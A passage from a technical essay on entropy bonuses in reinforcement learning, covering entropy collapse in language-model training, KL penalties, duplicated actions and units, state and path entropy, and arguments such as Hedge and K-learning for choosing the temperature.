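PAEC's lead over AER in majority voting, which scores the model's most common answer, also comes largely from a few problems. Three of the five tests are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. PAEC solved three more of those problems than AER, which accounts for about two thirds of its 2.9-point lead. The two methods differ by only 0.3 points in mean accuracy.

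Verma's final version of the search agent used Clip-Cov and Clip-Higher, with no entropy bonus. Its entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on two question-answering tests rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750, while entropy was falling. These entropy levels are more than three times the first version's starting level, and the final version changed several settings at once, so it is hard to say how much Clip-Cov contributed. Clip-Higher without Clip-Cov had only delayed the collapse.

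The clipping methods keep entropy up with an entropy coefficient of zero, so an extra nat of entropy adds nothing to the objective. In these experiments, developers wanted entropy because it helped the model learn.

### Staying near the reference model

Another remedy is a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. It keeps the new model's outputs from becoming much less varied than the reference's, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

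Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, and the penalty applies to whole answers. The optimal policy then answers correctly only 40% of the time with a coefficient of 1, and 88% of the time with a coefficient of 0.3. It keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so it preserves variety among correct answers at any coefficient, but noisy training may not.

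Huang and colleagues designed a conditional KL penalty for that case. It compares only the correct answers with one another, so the model can become more accurate without being penalized, for example when training makes every correct answer three times as likely. The penalty applies when training makes one correct answer ten times as likely and the others gain less.

In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems for up to 20 passes through the data. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited its reward. With no penalty, the model did better on problems like those in training, but its performance collapsed on a much harder test. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and reached higher accuracy.

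Cao and colleagues instead apply the ordinary penalty only at tokens where the model is already confident. The coefficient is 0.5 for most of these tokens, 2 for those that contribute most to collapse, and zero for all other tokens. They also order the training problems from easy to hard. With the penalty and the ordering together, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a mean accuracy of 44.0 across six tests, against 40.8 with a fixed entropy bonus and 34.9 with GRPO alone.

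Cao and colleagues' method protects tokens where the model is confident, whereas PAEC encourages entropy at tokens where it is uncertain. Both groups report improvements. When Cao and colleagues tried rewarding high-entropy tokens, mean accuracy was 39.9, slightly worse than with a bonus on all tokens. The best tokens to target may depend on the model or on details of the method.

### How much does the useful coefficient vary?

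According to Yang and colleagues, the AER research found that a fixed coefficient can be unstable across models, datasets and stages of training. Other experiments indirectly support this by showing how much the effect of a fixed bonus varies.

Cao and colleagues' bonus raised the mean accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.9 points, but it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition only from 24.4 to 25.4. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data from the same source and also got 24.4 with GRPO alone, but their bonus lowered the score to 21.6. The two groups used different settings, including the maximum answer length, and small choices can apparently decide whether a bonus helps.

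The effect of the bonus also depends on the task. When Chen and colleagues tested the same model outside mathematics, the bonus raised a programming score from 15.8 to 17.3 but lowered a graduate-level science score from 37.2 to 29.6. A developer who chose the coefficient for programming might worsen the model's answers to science questions.

### The temperature a user sets

Many language models let users set a temperature, T, for sampling text, which is separate from the training coefficient α. The model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 it uses its learned probabilities, at lower values it favours likely tokens more strongly, and in the limit as T approaches zero it always picks the most likely token.

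For a single choice with a plain entropy bonus, the training temperature α and the sampling temperature T multiply. In the three-action example, sampling at T = 2 from the policy trained at α = 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.616, 0.373 and 0.011, the same as the softmax policy for α = 0.2.

This equivalence fails for a language model writing a long answer. The training coefficient affects which answers the model explores and learns from, while the sampling temperature only reshapes the trained model's probabilities, one token at a time. When training uses a reference model, the sampling temperature also flattens or sharpens the reference model's distribution, which changing α would not do.

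Raising T cannot simply undo entropy collapse. Suppose training has reduced the probability of a useful alternative at the start of an answer to one in a million, while 100,000 unsuitable tokens share a total probability of 0.01%. At T = 1.5, the useful alternative rises to only about one in 11,000, while the unsuitable tokens rise to a total of about 9%. Excluding very unlikely tokens would keep out the unsuitable ones, but it would probably remove the useful alternative as well.

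### Different answers or different wording?

A model can have high token entropy because it considers different solutions or because it phrases one solution in many ways. Cao and colleagues distinguish these cases using semantic entropy. They sample several answers to a problem, group those with the same final result, and compute entropy over the groups. If eight differently worded solutions all end in 42, the semantic entropy is zero. If four end in 42 and four in 17, it is 0.693 nats. They use this measure to rank training problems by difficulty, so their work doesn't show whether an entropy bonus produces more distinct results.

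Scores from repeated attempts give some evidence of whether a model's answers differ in more than wording. If they differed only in wording, the answers to a problem would all be right or all be wrong, and extra attempts would not help. In Cao and colleagues' tests of the smallest model on the 2024 AIME problems, GRPO alone solved 57% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, although only 16% of its individual answers were correct. With an entropy bonus, the figures rose to 70% and 22%. Each version clearly gave more than one final answer to some problems, and the bonus helped the model solve four more of the 30 problems. But individual answers also improved, so the gain over 32 attempts may partly reflect a better model rather than a more varied one.

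Chen and colleagues found a clearer difference halfway through training, when their methods scored about the same as the alternatives on a single attempt but better over many attempts. This suggests that the extra entropy did produce different solutions.

Average token entropy can be misleading in the other direction too. Huang and colleagues show that the entropy of whole answers splits into three parts: uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, variety among correct answers, and variety among wrong ones. Wrong answers usually vary several times as much as correct ones. Suppose correct answers have 20 nats of entropy and wrong ones have 60. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, total entropy falls from 44.7 to 28.5 nats, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

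PAEC shows how hard it is to identify the tokens that matter. Yang and colleagues motivate it partly by arguing that connecting words have little influence on the solution, yet in their case study the method gave high weights to "Therefore", "Since" and "implies". These words often come just before a new step in the reasoning, but a model may also be choosing between "Therefore" and "Hence". They acknowledge that their score does not measure how much a token affects what follows.

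## What kind of variety does the entropy term pay for?

The entropy term rewards an agent for spreading probability over a list of actions that the designer wrote. Its size depends on how the designer divided behaviour into actions, the units used to measure those actions and how often the agent chooses. Even with a good list, entropy measures how unpredictable the next choice is, and an agent can be unpredictable while doing few different things, or do many different things in a predictable order.

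### Ten names for one action

In the example with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, listing the worst action twice raised its probability at α = 1 from 19% to 32%. Suppose the designer lists it under ten names instead. Each copy has weight exp(0.2), so together they have weight 10 × exp(0.2) = exp(0.2 + log 10). The agent behaves as if the worst action's reward had risen by log 10 = 2.30, and takes it 70% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.424, down from 0.809 when the action is listed once.

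The policy's entropy rises from 1.05 to 2.43 nats, but most of the 2.43 nats comes from choosing among ten identical copies of one action. If we merge the copies, the entropy over the three real actions is 0.81 nats, down from 1.05, so the agent's behavior has become less varied.

Including n copies of an action has the same effect as adding α log n to its reward, so the distortion is small at low temperatures. At α = 0.1, ten copies raise the worst action's probability only from 0.02% to 0.24%.

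Economists met this problem in models of how people choose. McFadden (1974), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, imagined a town where two thirds of travellers drive and one third take the bus. A second bus service then starts, identical to the first in every way that matters. The bus passengers should split between the two services, and the drivers should keep driving. But McFadden's model has the softmax form, in which the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on those two options. It therefore predicts that each bus will be half as popular as the car, which lowers the share of drivers to one half. The example is usually told with a red bus and a blue bus. Debreu had made the same objection in 1960 using recordings of music.

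Economists often fix the model by grouping the buses, so that travellers first choose between car and bus and then pick a bus. If the buses are identical, the group is worth no more than one bus. But somebody has to decide which options belong together, because that can't be worked out from the probabilities.

### Redundant actions in learning agents

Duplicated actions can stop a learning agent from finding its goal. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) put an agent in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid, with the only reward in the top left. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but its list of actions included "right" n times. As n grew, SAC stopped reaching the goal. Until the agent finds the reward, no reward offsets the entropy bonus, which is highest when the agent chooses evenly among the listed actions, counting each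 copy separately. With 35 copies of "right", an even choice means trying to move right 92% of the time.

Their remedy replaces the entropy of the action with the entropy of the next state. When actions have predictable effects, the bonus for taking action a becomes

−log(π(a) + the probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state),

which is the ordinary bonus after merging the duplicates. To find duplicates, the algorithm learns to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after it. If two actions could explain the same move, it treats them as one. The modified agent reached the goal. On simulated robots, the change helped a lot when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent, probably because frequent rewards guide the agent anyway.

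However, the remedy counts two actions as one if they lead to the same state, even if one of them uses more fuel or breaks something that the state does not record.

An agent also favours states that offer more actions, as in the two-door example. In *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) consider a choice between stopping and moving to a state with n equally useless actions. Both choices earn the same reward. Without discounting, the state with n actions has value α log n, and the agent stops with probability 1/(n + 1). Lowering the temperature doesn't change this probability, because the softmax divides α log n by α.

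In a larger test, the agent had to walk from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner, losing 1 per step. A grid with d dimensions gives the agent 2d actions. At α = 0.4, soft Q-learning took extremely long to finish once d exceeded 6. In six dimensions, choosing evenly among the 12 actions earns an entropy bonus of 0.4 × log 12 = 0.99 per step, just under the loss. In seven dimensions there are 14 actions and the bonus rises to 1.06, so the agent gains more than it loses by wandering.

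Mohammadpour and colleagues divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions, so that choosing uniformly at random earns the same bonus in every state. This solves the problem of states with many actions, but it doesn't treat copies of an action as one action. In the three-action example, with an effective temperature of 1 before copying, adding the ten copies lowers the temperature to 0.44. The agent then takes the worst action 48% of the time, compared with 70% without the rule and 19% without the copies.

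### Units of action

With continuous actions, a change of units has the same effect as the extra names. Multiplying an action by k adds log k per dimension to its differential entropy. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a robot whose acceleration is in metres per second squared in one program and in feet per minute squared in another. The second number is about 11,800 times larger, so the entropy is 9.4 nats higher for the same movements.

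This shift matters when episodes can end early, as with the simulated walker, and when the entropy target is fixed. Suppose an action must lie between −0.005 and 0.005. Its entropy can't exceed log 0.01 = −4.6 nats, so the usual target of −1 is impossible to reach. Mohammadpour and colleagues propose a target between the entropy of a uniform policy and that of the least random policy the designer would accept. Changing the units shifts both entropies equally, so the target shifts with them. The designer now has to choose the least random acceptable policy and where the target should lie between the two entropies.

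Some changes of description stretch one part of the range more than another, and these alter the policy even when the task never ends. For example, an electric heater's setting can be correctly described by its current or by its power, which is proportional to the square of the current. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and every setting earns the same reward. The current will be above one half 50% of the time if the policy maximises the entropy of the current, but 75% of the time if it maximises the entropy of the power, because half the current gives a quarter of the power.

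Jhaveri and colleagues penalize departures from a reference policy, which avoids this problem. The stretching multiplies the densities of the policy and the reference by the same factor, which cancels in the KL divergence. But a designer who wants a neutral reference still has to choose whether it is uniform in current or in power.

### How often the agent chooses

Halving the time between decisions doubles the number of random draws that receive the entropy bonus, while each draw controls half as much reward. Suppose one action yields a reward of 1.0 per second, another yields 0.2 per second, and neither affects what happens later. With the temperature fixed at α = 0.2, an agent that chooses once a second takes the better action 98% of the time. That falls to 88% if it chooses twice a second and 60% if it chooses ten times a second.

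Reducing α in proportion to the time step restores the original probabilities but not the original behaviour, because frequent random choices tend to cancel out. Suppose a robot moves left or right at one metre per second and tosses a coin to pick the direction. If it tosses once a second for ten seconds, its choices have 6.9 nats of entropy and its final position has a standard deviation of 3.2 metres. If it tosses a hundred times a second over the same period, the entropy rises to 693 nats but the standard deviation falls to 0.32 metres.

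### Randomness without variety, and variety without randomness

Three guard robots each patrol either the east or the west wing of a building every night for 100 nights. The first tosses a coin each night to choose the wing. The second alternates between the wings, starting in the east. The third tosses a coin on the first night and patrols the chosen wing on all 100 nights.

The alternating robot has no policy entropy if its state includes its memory of the previous night, because the state then determines where it goes next. If you ignore the memory and count its choices, it appears to follow a 50–50 policy with 0.693 nats of entropy. The robot that draws once is unpredictable before the draw, but makes the same choice every night afterwards.

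| Entropy (nats) | Coin every night | Alternating | One draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each night's choice, given the state, added up | 69.3 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The whole 100-night path | 69.3 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Where the robot is on each night, added up | 69.3 | 0 | 69.3 |
| Visits averaged over nights and many runs | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Visits within one run, on average | 0.688 | 0.693 | 0 |

The ordinary entropy bonus corresponds to the first row, apart from discounting. This bonus ranks the alternating robot last, although that robot covers the building at least as evenly as the others. An owner who worries that burglars will learn the schedule has good reason to prefer the coin, but one who only wants both wings inspected should prefer alternation. Drawing once would suit a company that runs a thousand such robots in a thousand buildings and wants to learn which wing has more break-ins.

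### Entropy over visited states

An alternative is to reward entropy in the states the agent visits. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that has no reward and tries to visit all states as evenly as possible. The algorithm estimates how often the current policy visits each state, then assigns a temporary reward that is larger for rarely visited states. It finds a good policy for that reward, adds that policy to a collection with a small weight, and repeats. The final agent picks one policy from the collection at random and follows it for the whole run, much as the third robot does.

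Their measure is the entropy of the average visits, shown in the fourth row of the table, and all three robots score the same on it. They tie because of a standard result that Hazan and colleagues rely on. For any policy with memory, some policy without memory has the same average distribution over states. The robot that tosses a coin every night is that memoryless policy for both of the others. The measure therefore cannot distinguish variety within a run from variety between runs.

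*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) instead adds up the entropy of the agent's situation at each step, which gives the third row. This sum is at least the entropy of the whole path and at most that entropy times the number of steps. The robots show both extremes, since the sum equals the path entropy for the nightly coin and is 100 times the path entropy for the single draw.

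The last row shows the variety within one run. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, show that deterministic policies with memory are enough to maximise it, whereas policies without memory generally fall short. The difference is largest in short runs. Over four nights, the coin-tossing robot averages 0.541 nats, while the alternating robot still gets 0.693. So an agent can vary its own run without randomising, though it does need to remember what it has done. Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

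State entropy can also be added to the reward as a bonus. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that action entropy usually adds noise along one dominant route, while state entropy spreads visits over several good routes. They trained agents on a simulated manipulation task and then put an obstacle across the best route. The agent with the state entropy bonus often got around it, while action entropy helped much less. The benefit shrank when the algorithm used few trial runs to evaluate each policy.

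A temperature chosen for one kind of entropy is no guide to the right temperature for the other. With γ = 0.99, choosing between two actions by coin toss at every step gives about 69 nats of discounted action entropy. The entropy of visits to 31 states can never exceed log 31 = 3.4 nats. At α = 0.1, the largest possible bonus is therefore 6.9 for action entropy and 0.34 for state-visit entropy.

Entropy over states also depends on how the states are listed. If a map divides one room into nine cells and leaves a second room of the same size as a single cell, visiting all cells equally means spending 90% of the time in the first room.

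### Path entropy as the whole aim

The entropy of a whole path has two sources, the agent's choices and the environment's own randomness. Tiapkin and colleagues show that it equals the expected sum, over the steps, of the action entropy and the entropy of the next state given the action. (*Mind Your Entropy* uses the name "trajectory entropy" for the discounted sum of action entropies alone, so the same name covers two quantities.)

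An agent that maximises path entropy can stay close to where it started. If actions have predictable effects and every state offers the same number of them, each sequence of actions is a different path, and the policy with the highest path entropy chooses every action with equal probability. On a long corridor this is a random walk. After 20 steps the agent is typically four or five positions from its start, although it could have reached any position up to 20 steps away.

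Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, make path entropy the only goal. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. The agent has no reward and maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action) ) ].

Food matters because an agent without energy can only stay still, so its entropy is zero for ever. In a grid of four rooms with a little food in each, their agent explored every room when it had energy and headed almost deterministically for food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food but sometimes moved at random lingered near one food source.

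With no reward in the objective, there is no exchange rate between reward and entropy. Multiplying α and β by the same number changes nothing, but their ratio still matters when the environment is random, because it sets the exchange rate between two kinds of entropy. In one experiment, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half of the time. With β = α, it was open almost always, because a free pet makes the next state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But a positive β can also attract an agent to a room where its actions have no predictable effect, especially if the agent is short-sighted.

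They also prove that −log p, up to a constant multiplier, is the only measure of a path's occupancy that is smooth, gives rarer paths more credit and adds up over steps, where p is the joint probability of an action and the state that follows it. Taken literally, the theorem requires β = α, because log p gives equal weight to the log probabilities of the action and the resulting state. Most of their experiments instead use β = 0, which may be sensible but isn't supported by the theorem. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot see everything, and its simulations also set β to zero, for simplicity.

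The principle also makes the number of actions matter by design, since an agent that values future freedom should prefer a state with more available actions. As in the two-door example, a penalty for departing from a uniform reference would remove this preference. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues add that, without rewards, the agent could then avoid every penalty by following the reference, so it would walk at random even next to a fatal drop. Using a reference policy to fix the problem of duplicated actions therefore also removes the value of having real alternatives, unless the designer can specify which alternatives are real.

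### Counting similar options as less than distinct

Ecologists have a related problem, because a pond with ten nearly identical species of snail seems less diverse than one with ten very different animals. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring Diversity*, add a table of similarities. The entry Zᵢⱼ is 1 if options i and j are the same for the purpose at hand, 0 if they have nothing in common, and in between otherwise. The version closest to Shannon's entropy is

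H_Z(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log(Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ).

An option is now surprising only if everything similar to it is also rare. The formula gives ordinary entropy when all options are completely distinct, and when some are exact copies, it gives the entropy after merging them. Baram and colleagues' bonus is the special case in which two actions have a similarity of 1 if they lead to the same next state and 0 otherwise.

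Partially similar actions fall between these cases. At α = 0.1, the agent in the three-action example mixes the two good actions, and its policy has 0.584 nats of entropy, equivalent to about 1.8 equally likely actions. If those two actions have a similarity of 0.8, the same policy has an H_Z of only 0.085 nats, equivalent to 1.09 distinct actions. If all three actions earned the same reward, an agent maximising ordinary entropy would take the dissimilar one a third of the time, while one maximising H_Z would take it 47% of the time.

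The measure fixes the problems caused by names and units. For continuous actions, a designer could define the similarity of two actions as exp(−distance/ℓ). Converting metres to feet rescales the distance and ℓ by the same factor, so the result stays the same. It is also never negative. However, the designer has to choose ℓ, the distance at which two actions start to count as different. For an action range of width 2, the most diverse policy is equivalent to 3 distinct actions if ℓ = 0.5 and to 21 if ℓ = 0.05.

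The time step is harder to handle, since applying H_Z to each choice doesn't change the number of choices. Applying it to whole paths would help, because the jittery paths of the robot that tosses a coin a hundred times a second would nearly all count as the same path. But the alternating guard robot would still score zero, whatever table of similarities the designer uses, because it has only one possible path and a single certain outcome always has zero entropy. To give it credit, the designer has to measure visits within a run.

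Using similarities also has practical drawbacks. A table for 100 actions needs 4,950 similarities, or a rule that generates them, and the right values depend on the purpose. For example, the difference between a red bus and a blue bus matters to a photographer but not to a commuter. The softmax formula also no longer always gives the best policy. Suppose three actions earn equal reward, the middle one has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, and those two have nothing in common. The most diverse policy never chooses the middle action, whereas with ordinary entropy the best policy always gives every action some probability.

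### Is a fixed list good enough?

A designer could reply that nobody lists the same action ten times. The controls of a machine or the legal moves in a game provide a natural list, and once that list is fixed, entropy gives a consistent way to compare policies. Every objective, including the reward, depends on some description of the world.

This is a fair reply within a single task. An engineer who picks α by looking at the resulting behaviour has already allowed for any quirks in the list of actions, and the quirks hardly matter at low temperatures. But the comparison with reward goes too far, because listing an action twice changes the entropy without changing the reward of any behaviour. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants the temperature to express the same preference across descriptions, because the effect of a given α depends on the list.

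Two reasonable lists of the actions available near a wall can also give an agent different incentives. The grid used by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote has five actions everywhere, including staying still, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. In a corner, three of the five actions therefore leave the agent in place, so choosing evenly among the five gives 1.61 nats of entropy over actions but only 0.95 over where the agent ends up. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, use a grid with nine actions, some of which are unavailable next to walls. Their agent has less entropy available in a corner than on open floor, which gives it a reason to avoid corners that is unrelated to food or danger and that an agent with five actions everywhere doesn't have.

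## Can any argument fix the right temperature?

After settling the list of actions and the unit of reward, a designer still has to choose α. With an annealing schedule or an entropy target, the designer has to choose the schedule or target instead. A few arguments derive a definite temperature from something other than taste, such as possible errors in the rewards, ignorance about which action is best, or the effort of finding out. For each argument, we should check what determines the temperature and whether the entropy term would remain if the errors, ignorance or effort disappeared.

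### Insurance against wrong rewards

For a single choice, any policy p satisfies

E_p[r] + αH(p) = min over q of E_p[r − α log q],

where E_p is the average over actions drawn from p, and q ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. The proof is one line. The average of −log q under p equals H(p) + KL(p‖q), which is smallest when q = p.

The right-hand side describes a game in which an imagined adversary sees the policy, picks q, and changes the reward of each action from r(a) to r(a) − α log q(a). Maximising reward plus entropy is the same as choosing the policy that does best against this adversary, and α sets how far the adversary can move the rewards. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, by Eysenbach and Levine, proves a multi-step version with α fixed at 1. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, by Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues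 (2022), extends the result to any temperature.

They also correct its interpretation. With a finite list of actions, −log q(a) is never negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and a guarantee that covers only increases is not much use. Brekelmans and colleagues therefore replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a uniform policy. The best policy stays the same, but the adversary can now lower some rewards if it raises others. If Δ(a) is the amount by which the reward of action a falls, the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

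(1/n) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1.

In the example with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the worst case at α = 0.1 makes all three actions worth 0.921. The best action loses 0.079, the second gains 0.021 and the worst gains 0.721. At α = 1, all three are worth 0.758, so the best action loses 0.242. In both cases the softmax policy earns the same amount whichever action it draws.

The inequality also limits what the guarantee covers. At α = 0.1, the adversary can lower the best action's reward by 0.05 only if it raises the other two by about 0.04 each, or by an equivalent pair of amounts. It can never lower one reward by as much as α log n, which is 0.11 here. A change that lowers one reward and leaves the others the same is outside the set at every temperature, so the theorem about rewards doesn't cover an obstacle that blocks only the best route.

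Eysenbach and Levine prove a separate theorem for changes in how the environment responds to actions. It applies when the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original reward and a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Computing the second term generally requires a model of the environment.

Their experiments give some evidence of robustness in practice. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Ordinary and maximum entropy agents both succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum entropy agent still succeeded, and neither coped with larger shifts. In a pushing task, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood large mid-episode disturbances.

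Another of their tests is less informative. They scored each agent on the worst-case reward, r − log π, in four control tasks, and the maximum entropy agent did better. But the average of r − log π is reward plus entropy, which is what that agent was trained to maximise.

This argument gives a value for α only if the designer specifies how wrong the rewards might be. If one action's reward might be up to 0.05 too high, while others may be too low, α has to exceed 0.05/log 3 ≈ 0.046 in the three-action example. The designer also has to accept the exponential shape of the adversary's budget. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that other convex penalties correspond to adversaries with other budgets, and few designers have reason to expect errors of one particular shape.

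Randomising also gains nothing if the adversary sees the action before changing the rewards, because it can then lower the reward for whichever action the agent drew by up to α log n. If the designer becomes certain that the rewards are right, the adversary's budget is zero, and so is the temperature.

### Learning from experience

An agent that doesn't yet know which action is best has another reason to spread its choices. The cleanest derivation of a temperature from this reason is for Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. On each of T rounds, the agent picks one of N actions, then sees what every action would have earned, a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards may follow no pattern, and an opponent may even have chosen them to mislead the agent. The agent's regret is the total reward of the single best action minus the agent's own expected total.

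Hedge gives each action a weight of exp(ηG), where G is the action's total reward so far and η is a learning rate. It then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. We can find the best value of η by tracking W, the sum of the weights.

1. W starts at N and ends at no less than exp(ηG\*), where G\* is the best action's final total. So log W grows by at least ηG\* − ln N.
2. In each round, log W grows by log Σ p(a) exp(ηr(a)). For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma limits this to η times the agent's expected reward, plus η²/8.
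3. Adding up the rounds and rearranging shows that the regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the agent slow to learn, and a large one makes it overreact to chance. The bound is lowest at η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √(T ln N/2).

Hedge's policy maximises the expected total reward so far plus H/η. Dividing by the number of rounds turns this into average reward plus α times entropy, with α = 1/(ηT) after T rounds, or

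α = 1/√(8T ln N).

With three actions, α is 0.107 after 10 rounds and 0.011 after 1,000. The regret bounds at those points are 2.3 and 23.4, or 0.23 and 0.023 per round.

The number of rounds, the number of actions and the range of the rewards fix this temperature completely. But T is the planned length of the game, so two agents with the same experience can need different temperatures. After 10 rounds of a 1,000-round game, the temperature on average reward is 1.07, ten times what it would be if the game were only 10 rounds long. Adding actions lowers the temperature. With 300 actions, it is 0.0047 after 1,000 rounds. Hedge's randomness disappears as T grows if one action stays clearly ahead, but persists if an opponent keeps the actions' average rewards very close together.

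The temperature is also only as good as the bound used to derive it. Hedge's rate protects against any sequence of rewards, but someone who knew that the rewards were fixed and free of noise could pick the best action after one round.

### Pricing uncertainty

Usually an agent sees only the reward of the action it took. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, derives a temperature for this harder case with an algorithm called K-learning. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's true value, and treats uncertainty as an attraction. If its belief about an action is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it scores the action at

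K = μ + σ²/(2τ),

where τ is the temperature. It then applies the softmax at the same τ.

Averaged over the agent's beliefs, the value of the best action is at most τ log Σ exp(K/τ), whatever τ is. K-learning picks the τ that makes this upper bound as low as possible, which also minimises a bound on the regret. At a high τ the entropy bonus makes the bound loose, and at a low τ the uncertainty bonuses do. Differentiating shows that at the best τ the two contributions are equal:

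τH = average of σ²/(2τ) over the policy.

Suppose each reward observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's estimates for the three actions are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The table shows the temperature after different amounts of experience for an agent with no earlier information. The last column uses a formula by Roy Fox, which Hu and colleagues cite as motivation for their count-based schedule. For two actions, the formula sets the temperature to the variance of the estimated gap between their rewards, divided by twice the mean of that gap. I apply it here to the two good actions.

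| Observations of each action | σ | K-learning temperature | K-learning probabilities | Fox's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.457, 0.396, 0.147 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.744, 0.256, 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.984, 0.016, 0 | 0.001 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both temperatures fall to zero as the agent learns, but at very different speeds. Fox's formula removes the bias that noisy estimates cause in value updates, whereas K-learning limits the reward lost while exploring. So even the right temperature for learning depends on which problem the temperature should solve.

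O'Donoghue also gives a simpler schedule that depends only on the round number. With three actions and a noise parameter of 1/2, it sets τ at 0.24 after 10 rounds and 0.037 after 1,000. These values are two to three times Hedge's, partly because a K-learning agent learns about only one action per round.

The relevant uncertainty is the agent's ignorance, not randomness in the outcomes. An agent that flips a biased coin many times becomes sure of the bias, although each flip stays unpredictable. As this ignorance disappears, K-learning's temperature goes to zero and the algorithm becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

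### Why the temperature can't do this alone

K-learning adds a bonus for uncertainty as well as an entropy term, and much of its effect comes from the bonus. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with a problem in which only one action's reward is unknown. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 2 or −2. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with enough rounds left tries the second action once, then repeats it if the reward was 2 and switches to the first action if it was −2.

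An agent that applies a softmax to its average estimates gives the second action, whose value is unknown, an estimate of 0, which is lower than the estimate for any other action. With 100 actions, it tries the second action 0.37% of the time at α = 1 and about once in two million choices at α = 0.1. Raising the temperature without limit only increases this to 1%. K-learning instead scores the second action by its whole range of possible values. At the temperature that minimises its bound, about 0.13, it picks that action 92% of the time.

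O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated the expected regret in this problem as the number of actions grew. The best possible strategy had an expected regret of 1.5 and K-learning had at most 2.2, but soft Q-learning's expected regret grew in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best temperature. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) later adapted K-learning to neural networks by training the policy to raise the optimistic score while a second update adjusts the temperature to lower that score.

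These results weaken the common argument that a fixed entropy bonus is a good tool for exploration. Randomness spreads trials over all the actions, including those the agent already understands, so a temperature on its own is often the wrong tool for learning, even when it is carefully set.

### The cost of finding out

Economists also derive the softmax formula from the theory of rational inattention, in which a person chooses how much to learn about which option is best because attention is costly. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that a particular cost of information leads to softmax choices. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) restates the result.

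The cost is λ times the mutual information between the options' payoffs and the person's choice, a measure of how much the choice depends on the payoffs. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities for a given set of payoffs and the person's overall choice probabilities. The problem therefore has the same form as staying near a reference policy, with λ as the temperature, and the solution is

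p(a | v) = p₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ p₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ),

where v(a) is the payoff of option a and p₀ is the person's average behaviour over all the payoffs that might occur. In this theory nobody chooses the reference policy separately, because it has to match the average of the behaviour it produces.

Suppose one of two restaurants is worth 1 and the other 0, and a visitor has no idea which is which. At λ = 0.5, the visitor learns enough to pick the good one 88% of the time. This takes 0.33 nats of information, which at this λ subtracts 0.16 from the expected reward of 0.88 and leaves 0.72, compared with 0.5 for a blind guess. The visitor always goes to the restaurant that seems better and gets no benefit from the 12% of visits to the bad one, though the choices look random to an onlooker who knows both restaurants.

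If the visitor could get information without effort, λ would be zero and the visitor would always choose correctly. The randomness also disappears if the visitor already knows the payoffs, even when λ is high. With known rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, there is nothing to find out, so p₀ puts all its probability on the first action. An agent with an ordinary entropy bonus would keep mixing the two good actions. The two theories share a formula but predict different behavior when the rewards are known, which is the case that matters for a taste for variety.

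### Measuring the price of information

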